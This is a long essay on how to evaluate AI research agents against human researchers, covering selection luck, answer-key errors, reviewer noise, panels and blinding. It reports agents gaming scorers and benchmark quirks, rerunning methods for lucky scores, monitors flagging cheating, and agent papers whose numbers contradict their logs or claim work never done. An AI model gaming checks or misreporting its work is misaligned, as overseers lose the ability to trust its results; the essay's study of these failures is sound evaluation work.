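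The average does not show how erratic the agent was. On a problem about processing text from materials science, one run scored 0.49 and the other two produced no valid result. Only one of the 15 runs, on explaining a model's predictions on time series, beat the best method the agent had started with. That run also beat the original paper overall, although on one of the two measures the agent's best score was below that of the starting code.

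Even the 0.76 overstates the agent's progress, because an agent can score above zero on this scale without improving on the starting code. On a problem about learning new categories without forgetting old ones, the agent's best run scored 0.94, but the unchanged starting code would have scored 0.99. A score like PGR, which sets the starting point at zero, would have made the lack of progress obvious.

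The average is the right figure for someone who will run the agent once, and the best of three is right for someone who can afford three runs and tell which is best. ResearchGym uses a scoring program to identify the best run, but a laboratory working on a problem without a scorer may pay for three runs and pick the wrong one.

### Search and luck

Trying many ideas and keeping the best is a legitimate and large part of research, but the winner's score can overstate its true quality. Each score reflects both quality and luck, and a method that comes first out of 150 has probably benefited from both.

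Let σ_q be the standard deviation of the methods' true quality and σ_e that of the noise in their scores. If both are normal, the share of the winner's lead over the average method that is real is on average

σ_q² ÷ (σ_q² + σ_e²)

Suppose 150 methods have an average quality of 40, with a σ_q of 8 and a σ_e of 6. The scores then have a standard deviation of 10, and the winner scores about 66. On average, 64% of its 26-point lead over the mean comes from its quality, so it should score about 57 on fresh data. If all 150 methods were equally good, with the same noise, the winner would still score about 56, which would also look like a success before the retest, but it would fall back to 40 on fresh data.

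This is a particular problem for agents that copy one another. Chen and colleagues found that 98% of the methods their agents proposed for one problem used the same basic approach. When methods differ little in quality, luck has more influence on which ranks first.

Retesting with new random seeds or new test questions will expose a method that won by luck, but not one that exploits a quirk of the benchmark. Chen and colleagues had one team of agents train a model to resist prompt injection, which means ignoring instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The team could see its score on only one benchmark, where its best method closed 71% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. On two other benchmarks for the same problem, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and scored worse than the untrained model on the other (−12%).

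Investigators should choose the winner first, then test it once on a different kind of data. If they retest ten finalists and report the best result, luck will again influence which one they pick.

### Nine agents and a test they could reuse

Wen and colleagues' agents had unlimited scored submissions and reached 0.97 on the test that guided their search. They gamed the scorer and also found ways to avoid solving the intended problem. On the mathematics data, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. On the coding data, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. The investigators had not predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found others.

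Luck is still unlikely to explain the whole gap between 0.23 and 0.97. If a thousand methods were equally good, chance would put the best one 0.74 above the average only if the scores had a standard deviation of 0.23, which is as large as the researchers' result. Gradual fitting to the test is a more serious worry, because an agent can build up an advantage over many rounds by picking the best seed, training from that model and picking again.

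The scores on mathematics and coding are better evidence, since the agents had developed the methods on chat data. Selection still affected these scores somewhat, because Wen and colleagues allowed some tuning of the methods' settings on the new data. But the team had also tuned the human baselines, and the agents' best method scored about twice as high as the human baseline even on coding, the weaker of its two subjects.

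The method's gain on Claude Sonnet 4 was half a point, which was within the noise. This failure is hard to interpret because the two accounts describe the method differently. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective, but the technical account identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. The method estimates how often the weak teacher is wrong on different kinds of example and corrects the labels accordingly. Neither account reports a production test of the method that reached 0.97.

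Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit the production model's knowledge because they prompted it only for a one-letter choice between two answers. They also warn that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets, which could also explain the failure. One attempt isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The study gives good evidence that, on a problem with a clear score, about $18,000 worth of agent work can produce a method much better than four carefully tuned published ones. It gives little evidence about how the agents compare with researchers who are also trying to invent a new method. To find out, Anthropic could ask researchers to invent methods too, and give both sides the same small number of scored submissions.

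### About 150 methods against a few human ideas

In August 2026 Chen and colleagues published a comparison involving far more people. They tested whether agents could train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small models, such as deception and sycophancy (caving to a user's stated belief). For each behaviour, five agents using Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes per attempt, saw the scores and tried again.

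The human baseline came from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours to write down each idea, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven problems. Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas, trained a model three times with each one and scored the results. The 28 researchers could not see a score and then improve their idea.

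A method's score is the share of the gap between the untrained model's performance and perfect performance that it closes, combined across three to five benchmarks. A method scores zero if it significantly damages the model's general abilities. The table is based on Chen and colleagues' figures and leaves out this penalty for the human ideas, so three of those ideas score higher in the table than they did officially.

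| Problem | Agent methods | Human ideas | Best agent method | Best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 163 | 6 | 82% | 68% |
| Jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise) | 152 | 7 | 67% | 10% |
| Power seeking | 162 | 1 | 41% | 23% |
| Sycophancy | 221 | 4 | 26% | 12% |
| Prompt injection | 151 | 3 | 79% | 15% |
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of the goal) | 44 | 5 | 96% | 0% |
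| Social bias | 170 | 4 | 60% | 0% |

The agents won on all seven problems, but they had far more attempts. If human and agent ideas were equally good and equally varied, the best agent method would still lead, on average, by about 2.7 standard deviations on power seeking, where people submitted one idea, and by 1.3 on jailbreaks, where they submitted seven. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that taking the best of roughly 150 methods biases the agents' result upwards. They also say this isn't a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't iterate.

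The scoring especially disadvantages the researchers, whose ideas were not revised after testing. Chen and colleagues combine the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root, so an idea that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third gets zero overall. An agent would see the zero and try to improve the third result, but a researcher's idea got no second attempt. The check on general abilities has the same effect. It is also fairly loose, since a method can lose around 11 points on a test and still pass, and an agent with 150 tries has many chances to finish just within that limit.

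The number of attempts doesn't fully explain the agents' advantage. On reward hacking, the agents beat all five human ideas almost immediately. Across the seven problems, they overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average (95% interval 1.9 to 10.9). Running five agents for that long at $4 an hour each costs about $130, not counting processors or the literature review the agents received beforehand. A single human idea cost up to $1,200.

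Chen and colleagues could make a fairer comparison from data they already have. Every agent made its first proposal before seeing a score for any of its own work. Comparing equal numbers of these proposals and the human ideas would show whether agents or humans have better ideas before feedback.

Some agents reran the same method in the hope of getting a better score by luck, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, 26 of them for this reason. Only one of those 26 reached the top three for its problem, and Chen and colleagues never chose a flagged method as a winner.

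They also tested the winners more carefully than Wen and colleagues had. For each problem, they picked the leading method that did best on a benchmark the agents had never seen. They then tested it with Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour in another. They had not used the audit to choose any method, so selection did not bias its results. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones on almost every problem. This is strong evidence that the agents' methods work, at least on small models and on behaviour that such an audit can detect.

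The comparison with people is weaker evidence that the agents' ideas work better than the human ideas, because it used the benchmarks on which the agents had been trying to improve their scores. An appendix gives a reason to doubt that the highest scores mean much. For two problems, Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different points in the ranking and scored each model from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

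| Method's place in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Bottom tenth | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement came between the bottom and middle methods. On deception, the top method did no better than a middling one. A human idea that closed 68% of the gap on the benchmarks might therefore do as well in an audit as the agents' ideas, which closed 82%. Chen and colleagues treat the pattern as an open question because they had only four methods per problem. They could learn a lot by auditing the best human ideas too.

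### Starting agents from human ideas

The best-matched comparison in the August study is between agents and other agents. Chen and colleagues ran 30 new searches that each started from one of the human ideas, and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups worked on the same problems and could try the same number of methods, so picking the best result helped both equally. Both groups got similar scores.

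Giving a team several human ideas didn't help either. Chen and colleagues compared three kinds of team on jailbreaks, with seven runs of each kind. One kind had no human idea, one shared a single idea, and one had five agents that each started from a different idea. Starting from five ideas made the search more varied at first, but the variety disappeared within about 20 methods. The teams with no human idea finished slightly ahead, but the difference was well within the uncertainty.

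These results suggest that an eight-hour proposal from an experienced researcher adds little to what an agent can find for itself. Chen and colleagues point out that the results don't show that agents can do without human ideas, because every team began by reading the published literature. Similar scores also don't establish that the two kinds of search are equivalent, because the investigators didn't set an equivalence margin in advance.

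Trouble running experiments may also have limited the agents more than a lack of ideas did. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave their GPT-5 agent a short description of each original paper's method. The agent still failed to beat the starting code on any of the five problems, mostly because it couldn't get the experiments to work or finish in time.

### One agent team against a company's training

Chen and colleagues also compared agents with the work of a whole organisation. They gave agents using Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. The agents trained it on more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best dataset, with around 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an audit of ten kinds of bad behaviour. The version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released closed 72%.

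The two sides had different jobs, which makes the saving less remarkable than it looks. The agents worked to improve their score on that audit, and the investigators used the same audit to pick the agents' best result. Anthropic's full training had to prepare the model for everything its users might ask. The agents' model might do much worse on problems outside the ten, and Chen and colleagues caution that the result doesn't apply to alignment as a whole. A fairer test would audit both models for kinds of bad behaviour that the agents had not been told about.

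## Judging research when no answer key exists

Chen and colleagues could compare the agents' version of Opus 4.8 with Anthropic's because both had audit scores. Most research produces a paper or a proposal instead, and someone has to judge how good it is. If those judgements are biased towards one side, adding more researchers and tasks won't remove the bias.

### How doctors settle who was ill

Breast cancer studies rely on follow-up as well as biopsies because doctors don't biopsy women whose mammograms look normal. For conditions that no single test can settle, a panel of clinicians may review everything known about the patient and agree on a diagnosis.

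Investigators can also combine sources of evidence. *Evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of two point-of-care tests for COVID-19* used PCR, a laboratory method that detects genetic material, as its reference standard. When a point-of-care test disagreed with PCR, the investigators also checked antibody tests, further PCR tests, and hospital and death records.

The standard has to be independent of the methods being compared. Suppose a study compares software with radiologists at detecting cancer, but doctors biopsy only the women whom the radiologists call back. If the software spots a cancer that the radiologists missed, no biopsy confirms it, and the study may count the finding as a false alarm.

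Partial dependence is harder to notice. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for detecting pathogens* reviews studies of a PCR-based test for gut infections. Four of the studies used other PCR tests to settle disagreements between the new test and older methods. The review doesn't count these checks as independent, because PCR tests tend to agree with one another. When the new test found a pathogen that the older methods hadn't, the checks generally supported the new test. An AI model that grades another AI model's research may not be an independent check either.

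*Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* compared two tests for respiratory viruses. Where the two disagreed about one of four common viruses, the study used a third test and treated the majority result as correct. It scored both tests against the same consensus, which is fair, but each test's own result counted toward that consensus. If two of the three tests made the same mistake, the study would have scored that mistake as correct.

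### What can replace a biopsy

Research has several possible reference standards. The table lists them roughly in order of how little they depend on anyone's opinion.

| Standard | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Measured result on held-out data | A method works on data its inventor never used | Whether the score captures what matters |
| Replication | Someone else gets the same result | Whether the result is interesting or useful |
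| Proof checking | A conclusion follows from its assumptions | Whether the theorem was worth proving |
| Expert panel | Specialists find the work sound and important | Mistakes and tastes that the specialists share |
| Peer review | A few reviewers would publish the paper | Most of what isn't in the manuscript |
| AI judge | The work meets criteria that someone wrote down | Qualities that are hard to write down |

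Even when an agent replicates a known result, someone has to decide whether it succeeded. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) gave agents an hour to reproduce a figure from a well-known paper, often on a smaller scale than the original. An agent could produce a matching plot without running the right experiment, so their AI judge also scores whether the experiment tests what the paper describes, and it can rerun the agent's code. Falck and colleagues compared the judge with 117 rankings by 20 doctoral students and PhD holders.

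A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but the formal statement may not quite match the one mathematicians had in mind. People have to read proofs that aren't formalized, as they do in First Proof, a challenge of unpublished research problems in mathematics. Checking only the final answer is easier but shows less. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark in theoretical physics, requires a solution to get the conventions right and establish when the final formula applies, as well as get the formula itself right.

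### How much reviewers disagree

Peer review is the usual standard for research, and NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has measured how consistent it is. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers had two separate committees review the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. About half of the variation in reviewers' scores was subjective.

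These figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. Two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would disagree on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75, or 37.5%, of the papers. Real committees disagree on 25%, so peer review removes only about a third of the disagreement that chance would produce.

One accepted paper is weak evidence that an agent does good research, especially since a laboratory can submit many papers and announce only the acceptances. According to the NeurIPS figures, a paper that one committee rejects has about a one in six chance of being accepted by another. If ten papers each have that chance, at least one will be accepted 84% of the time.

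AI reviewers are cheaper, and investigators can test them on papers that have already been accepted or rejected. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which reads only the manuscript, on 200 human papers submitted to ICLR, another leading conference. ICLR had accepted half of them. The tool's reviews favoured acceptance for 76% of the accepted papers and 52% of the rejected ones.

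The AI reviewer's results may look worse than they are because the conference's decisions are themselves a noisy standard. A second NeurIPS committee would accept about 50% of the papers the first committee accepted and 17% of those it rejected, a difference of 33 percentage points. The AI reviewer's difference was 24 points. The comparison is rough because the conferences differ, but it suggests that the AI reviewer is far too lenient and not hugely worse than a human committee at telling accepted papers from rejected ones.

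Zhang and colleagues also report that human reviewers scored accepted papers 1.52 points higher than rejected ones, while the AI reviewer scored them only 0.25 points higher. This comparison is unfair to the AI reviewer, because the conference used the human scores in deciding which papers to accept.

### Judging plans and judging results

A proposal takes much less time to produce and judge than a finished study, but judgements of the two can disagree. In a 2024 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, expert judges rated a language model's research ideas as more novel but less feasible than ideas from experts (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond fabrication*). In the team's second study, in 2025, people carried out ideas of both kinds, and the model's apparent advantage in novelty largely disappeared, according to Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Into the Unknown*.

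One likely reason is that a plan can be exciting because nobody has yet found out what is wrong with it. Suppose one idea would be worth 9 points if it worked and has a 20% chance of working, while another would be worth 5 and has a 70% chance. Their expected values are 1.8 and 3.5. Someone reading the proposals can see that the first idea would be the bigger discovery, but has to guess how likely each is to work. A proposal can also leave out the hard parts, such as where to find suitable data. And the person who carries out an idea may have to drop its most original part to get the rest to work.

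Results are not always a good guide to the quality of an idea, since a good idea can fail because of bad luck or clumsy execution. Investigators comparing ideas from AI agents and human researchers should randomly assign the ideas to the people who will carry them out, so that neither side gets more skilled help.

The models' advantage over Jim Snyder on research design might also shrink if someone ran the studies. A recent study of 900 agents in 35 laboratories found almost the reverse of Si's first result. The agents' research was more rigorous than human work but introduced far fewer new concepts, according to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026). The two studies may use different definitions of novelty, and they tested AI from different years.

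### Grading by people who answered the same question

Blind reviewers may know little about the exact question a paper tries to answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues used a different method, which they call a shadow evaluation. They took the agents' questions from unpublished papers and had the researchers who wrote those papers, and had already spent months on the questions, review the agents' work.

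Kirgis and colleagues did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about whether researchers can describe a language model's personality as a position in a "trait space" and control it by changing the model's weights. The other was about how to detect that a model for tabular data has become less accurate because the incoming data have changed, before anyone knows the correct answers.

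Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for up to six days, with $3,000 of model credit, processors for experiments and full web access. The original authors helped set the budgets and wrote the questions without hinting at a solution. During the runs, Kirgis and colleagues fixed a software bug, extended the five-day deadline by a day and asked the agents to make their papers more readable, but gave no advice specific to either question.

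The original authors used a conference review form.

| | Personality paper | Tabular data paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The agents started well, reviewing the literature, running hundreds of experiments and proposing hypotheses much like the original authors' early ideas. But they then tested those hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and gave up the most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours. The agent working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they failed and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that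 paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents left more than half of their model credit unspent.

AI reviewers also raised many of the same objections as the human experts. One agent's own reviewer rejected ten drafts in a row. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues point out that they can't tell how good the AI reviewers were, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

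Kirgis and colleagues also gave the tabular data question to GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex, to check that the failures weren't peculiar to one model or its software. The model had the same limits on time and money but spent the $3,000 in just over two days. It did better by finding a dataset with a real change in the data, but again its experiments were too small and it contributed nothing new. This is Kirgis and colleagues' own reading of the run, so it is weaker evidence than a review by the original authors.

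The argument for such graders is that they know which approaches fail and can tell whether an answer would have helped them. Their grading is also close to how laboratories would use agents, with a researcher handing over a question, getting a paper back and deciding whether it is useful.

The main argument against using these reviewers is that they are not independent. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answer to the question. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, added in a comment not meant for the review that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". An agent that found a good but very different answer might get an unfairly low score. The reviewers are also coauthors of the shadow evaluation, and some of its core team disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is imminent. A thorough review takes days,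 so the method is hard to use on many papers.

These biases probably didn't change the verdicts here. Concluding that something is impossible after a few failed attempts is a mistake whoever makes it, and both papers broke the conference's page limit. A bigger problem is that the study had no human comparison. NeurIPS has rejected about three quarters of human submissions too, and the original authors took far longer than six days. The study shows that the agents fell well short of a publishable paper, but not how they compare with researchers given the same six days. To find that out, Kirgis and colleagues could give the question to a second human team and have outside experts grade its paper alongside the agents' work.

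### Checking a paper against the work behind it

Investigators can ask an expert to write down beforehand what a good answer must contain, instead of asking for an overall verdict. Lee and colleagues built *Into the Unknown*, published in October 2026, this way. Ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to 15 of their own papers, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. They also set conditions each follow-up had to meet. Claude Opus 5 turned the proposals and conditions into detailed instructions and marking criteria, and the scientists made 112 corrections.

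Nine agents attempted every problem with no time limit, and they knew the conditions. An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, then read each paper together with its code and logs and asked three things:

- Is the paper honest about the work? For example, do its numbers match the logs?
- Did the agent hand in everything the task required?
- Does the work meet the scientist's conditions for success?

A submission had to satisfy every criterion under all three. None of the 135 did, and 114 failed the integrity check. In 90 submissions the paper didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the agent claimed to have done work it hadn't. The 21 that passed the integrity check came from three agents: GPT-6 Astra (11 of its 15 papers), GPT-5.6 Sol (six) and Claude Opus 5.5 (four).

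The results depend heavily on requiring a perfect score. If satisfying 90% of the scientist's conditions were enough, GPT-6 Astra would have met the third requirement on four papers, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on three each.

"Failed the integrity check" also sounds more like fraud than it usually was. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found typical failures in the released files, such as a paper that reported 400 rounds of training when, according to the logs, it was 320. They also traced a sample of numbers from 18 papers. Of the 53 numbers without proper support, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to something else. For example, one agent reported a standard deviation as an average error, and others credited a new method with the old method's result. The other six numbers had no source.

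Checking only whether a number appears somewhere in the files would miss nearly all of these errors. The judge has to find out which experiment produced the number. This is hard for AI judges too. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the relevant extracts, it accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed numbers.

*Into the Unknown* has no human participants, so it is unclear how human researchers would have done. Human papers also contain plenty of mistakes. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a study that used a program called statcheck to recompute p-values in psychology papers and found at least one inconsistency in about half of them. An audit that fails a paper for a single mismatch would probably fail many human papers, so a fair comparison would apply it to papers by both agents and humans.

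The pass rate also depends on the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions with the same criteria. It passed 12 on integrity, whereas GPT-6 Astra had passed six. Each judge was highly consistent when it regraded a paper, so consistency alone doesn't show that either was right. Both ranked OpenAI's agents first, which is some reassurance that GPT-6 Astra didn't do so just because some of the papers were its own.

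Lee and colleagues compared their judge with the scientists, who each reviewed three AI-written follow-ups to their own paper without knowing which agent had written which. The judge agreed with all 41 of their criticisms about whether a paper had achieved its goal. On scientific quality and impact, it agreed with only 69% of the criticisms that the marking criteria covered. One scientist complained that the papers "do not tell a story", which is hard to turn into a criterion. Agreement about faults doesn't show that the judge would recognise an excellent paper, since it saw hardly any.

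Reviewers can judge a paper quite differently when they have access to its code and results. Zhang and colleagues had three agents, using older models, write 117 computer science papers. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which saw only the manuscripts, gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, close to its estimate of 5.42 for the average human submission to ICLR. AI reviewers that could also inspect the code and results scored Claude Code's papers 0.85 points lower. Manual checks found numbers that didn't match the underlying results in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. Nobody inspected the files behind the human papers, so the agents' lower scores can't be fairly compared with the humans' 5.42.

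### When the experts' answers are wrong

Even where an answer key exists, it may contain mistakes. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. Most are variations on published calculations, and all have answers that are easy to check but hard to guess.

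GPT-6 Astra, with web access, got 49 of the 50 problems right at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46. Each agent tried each problem only once, so a difference of one or two problems means little.

At first, Astra appeared to have got several more wrong. Chandra and colleagues then went back to the experts and found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. In each of these cases, Astra's answer matched the corrected one. If they had treated the original key as final, they would have counted the experts' mistakes as Astra's. Even an agent that is always right can only score as high as the share of correct answers in the key, so scoring against a flawed key hides the cases in which AI outperforms the people who wrote it.

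The corrections also give a rough human score. Against the corrected key, the experts got several of their own 50 problems wrong and Astra got one wrong. This isn't a proper comparison, since the experts weren't taking a test, but they had chosen the problems and often had code from a similar calculation, which should have helped them.

Correcting an answer key only where it disagrees with the answers being graded can introduce bias. Medical researchers call this practice discrepancy analysis. When a new test disagrees with the reference standard, they use a further test to settle the case, but they don't recheck cases where the two agree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* says the practice is typically not recommended because it gives biased estimates. The bias usually favors the new test, because rechecking only the disagreements can turn its apparent errors into successes but not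 the reverse.

Suppose an agent and a researcher answer the same 100 problems, and each truly gets 80 right. The answer key is wrong on ten of the 100 problems. On the other 90, each gets 72 right. On the ten with a wrong key, the agent gets the first eight right and gives the key's wrong answer on the last two. The researcher gives the key's wrong answer on the first two and gets the last eight right.

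| How the investigators handle the key | Agent | Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it as it is | 74 | 74 |
| Correct it where the agent disagrees, and rescore only the agent | 82 | 74 |
| Correct it where the agent disagrees, and rescore both | 82 | 78 |
| Correct it where either disagrees, and rescore both | 80 | 80 |

Rescoring both sides isn't enough if only the agent's objections led to corrections. If the agent and the researcher both made the same mistake as the key, even the last method would miss it. This could matter for *TheoPhysEval*, since some of the experts had used AI to help solve their problems. To find shared mistakes, investigators need to recheck a random sample of the answers all three agreed on.

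Some medical researchers avoid the bias by leaving the answer key unchanged. *Commercial Nucleic-Acid Amplification Tests for Diagnosis of Pulmonary Tuberculosis in Respiratory Specimens*, a review of many studies, used results from before discrepancy analysis wherever it could. In *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, investigators examined disputed results and published their findings, but didn't change the main accuracy figures. This makes sense when the test used to settle disputes may also be wrong. In physics, though, an expert can often find the exact line where a calculation went wrong, and it makes no sense to keep grading against an answer known to be false. Reporting the score both before and after correction shows readers how much the correction changes it.

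### Running a panel of judges

For research without a key, several judges should score each paper independently, and none of them should belong to either side. If half of the variation in one reviewer's scores is subjective, and reviewers' subjective opinions are independent of each other, the share of variation in the average of k reviewers' scores that reflects real differences between papers is

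k ÷ (k + 1)

The reliability of the average score is 50% with one reviewer, 75% with three and 90% with nine. Three is a reasonable minimum, since each further reviewer adds less. Adding reviewers doesn't correct for preferences they all share, such as for a fashionable method, so it is better to recruit them from different research groups.

The judges need the code and logs from both the agents and the human researchers. Agents record nearly everything they do, but people often delete failed experiments and leave their reasoning unwritten. Investigators therefore have to set up record-keeping for the human researchers before the work begins. Otherwise, the judges will find more faults in the agents' papers because they have more of the agents' records to inspect.

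When judges disagree, averaging their scores can hide a factual mistake. If one judge gives a paper 5 out of 6 and another gives it 2 because the main experiment used the wrong data, someone should check the files to find out who is right. A judge who hasn't scored the paper can do this and record the reason. If the judges disagree only about how important the question is, there may be no fact to check, and it is better to report the disagreement than to force a consensus. The investigators should decide in advance how large a score difference triggers this review, use the same threshold for agents and humans, and keep the original scores. They should also check some papers on which the judges agreed, for the same reason as with an answer key.

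It also helps to slip in a few papers of known quality, including some very good ones and some with a serious planted error. Judges who accept or reject them all can't tell us much about the other papers.

All this takes a lot of expert time. If 24 agent papers and 24 human papers each get three judges, and each review takes two days, the reviews alone take 288 working days, more than a year's work for one person. AI judges can save much of that time by tracing numbers to logs and comparing the code with the paper, if people check a sample of their verdicts. Lee and colleagues recommend a similar division of labour, in which an AI judge checks the conditions a scientist has written down and experts decide whether the research is good.

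## Blinding the judges

A judge who knows that an AI agent wrote a paper may mark it down for that reason, or may score it too high because they are impressed that an agent could write it at all. Medical investigators try to prevent this kind of bias by blinding. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting clinical trials, defines blinding as withholding information about who got which treatment from people whom it might influence. Benjamin Franklin, often credited with the idea, showed that mesmerism, a popular healing technique of the time, was a sham by blindfolding people so that they couldn't tell when he was applying it.

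Blinding is different from concealed allocation, which comes earlier in a study and, unlike blinding, is always possible. Allocation is concealed if the person enrolling participants can't find out which group the next participant will join. In a nested comparison, a coordinator who knew that the next volunteer would get Task 5, where the agent had done badly, could save that place for a weaker researcher. A computer that reveals the task only after someone has enrolled prevents this.

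Blinding is separate from independence. A judge from another university is independent but may know who wrote each paper, while a member of the team that built the agent could score the papers blind.

### Whom to blind

It is clearer to list which groups were blinded than to call a study "double-blind". *Blinding in Clinical Trials* reports that investigators who had used the term gave 15 different definitions of it, and that a trial might blind up to 11 groups of people.

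| Group | Can investigators blind them? | Risk if they know |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Usually, unless they recognise the work | They score the author instead of the paper |
| Data analysts | Yes, by replacing names with codes | They choose the analysis that favours the side they expect to win |
| Support staff | Sometimes | They give one side more help |
| Human researchers | Only to the fact that they are competing with an agent | They try unusually hard, or give up |
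| Staff who run the agent | No | They restart or repair runs that are going badly |

TasteVal blinded the Coder, a support role, by not telling it whether it was working for a person or a model. Hiding a study's purpose from the human researchers is harder to justify, since people normally have a right to know it. An ethics board might allow it if the investigators explain everything afterwards.

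Each paper needs its own code. If all the agent's papers are labelled A, a judge who recognises one as the agent's work will know that the others are too.

### What blinding prevents

*The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) combined 47 studies of how blinding affects medical trials. The most direct evidence on assessors comes from 83 trials in which blinded and unblinded assessments could be compared within the same trial. Odds ratios from unblinded assessors were 0.86 times those from blinded ones (95% interval 0.81 to 0.92), which made treatments look better. For example, if blinded assessors found that a drug cut the odds of a bad outcome by 20%, unblinded assessors would typically report a cut of about 31%.

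The bias from unblinded judges depends on how much judgement the outcome requires. In *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a review of similar studies, unblinded assessment made almost no difference when objective and subjective outcomes were analysed together (a ratio of 1.01). For subjective yes-or-no outcomes alone, the ratio was 0.64, but this came from a single study. Blinding is needed when a judge rates a paper's significance, but not when a program computes a PGR.

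In medicine, the bias usually favours the new treatment, which the investigators tend to hope will work. With AI research it could favour either side, because some judges are enthusiastic about AI and others are tired of machine-written papers. With only three judges on a panel, the direction of the bias may depend on who agreed to take part.

### What blinding costs

The people best able to judge a paper are often the hardest to blind. The shadow evaluation did not try to blind the original authors, who would have recognised their own paper if it had been among those they judged. A doctoral student grading for SnyderBench may well recognise a highly cited paper by Jim Snyder, even in condensed form. Judges from a neighbouring field are easier to blind but more likely to miss a subtle mistake.

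Blinding also conflicts with giving judges the code and logs, because a log with hundreds of commands an hour through the night shows that the researcher wasn't human. One solution is to have blinded judges score the paper while other people, who know or can guess who wrote it, check whether its numbers match the files. Blinding matters less for that check because it involves less opinion.

Investigators sometimes have to handicap one side so that judges can't tell which side it is. *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023) compared software with sonographers at measuring how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. The software could have measured every heartbeat in a recording, which guidelines favour, but sonographers rarely have time for that, so the investigators showed cardiologists the software's work on only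 one beat. The software still won, but if it had lost, they couldn't have said whether it would have done better measuring every beat.

### Thirty-two physics proposals

*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, by Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, reports a small study that shows how hard it is to hide who wrote a text. Experts supplied a title, background and goal for each of eight research projects, on subjects from black holes to laser machining. For each project, a graduate student or postdoc who worked on the topic wrote a one-page proposal without AI. Students from other specialities gave the same information, in a fixed prompt, to the versions of ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek available in mid-2025 and took each model's first answer. This produced eight human and 24 AI proposals.

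All the proposals followed one template, with at most five steps and under 300 words of methodology. Liu and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to correct typos and grammar in the human proposals with minimal changes to the content.

Four of the paper's authors, all faculty members or senior postdocs, read every proposal, as did Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5. They guessed whether each one came from a person or an AI, then scored it from 1 to 5 on clarity, methods, resource planning, and feasibility. Liu and colleagues also tried a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

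| Reviewer | AI texts identified | Human texts identified | Average score, AI texts | Average score, human texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four people | 79% | 72% | 3.51 | 3.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 4.47 | 3.59 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 | 100% | 100% | 4.41 | 3.47 |
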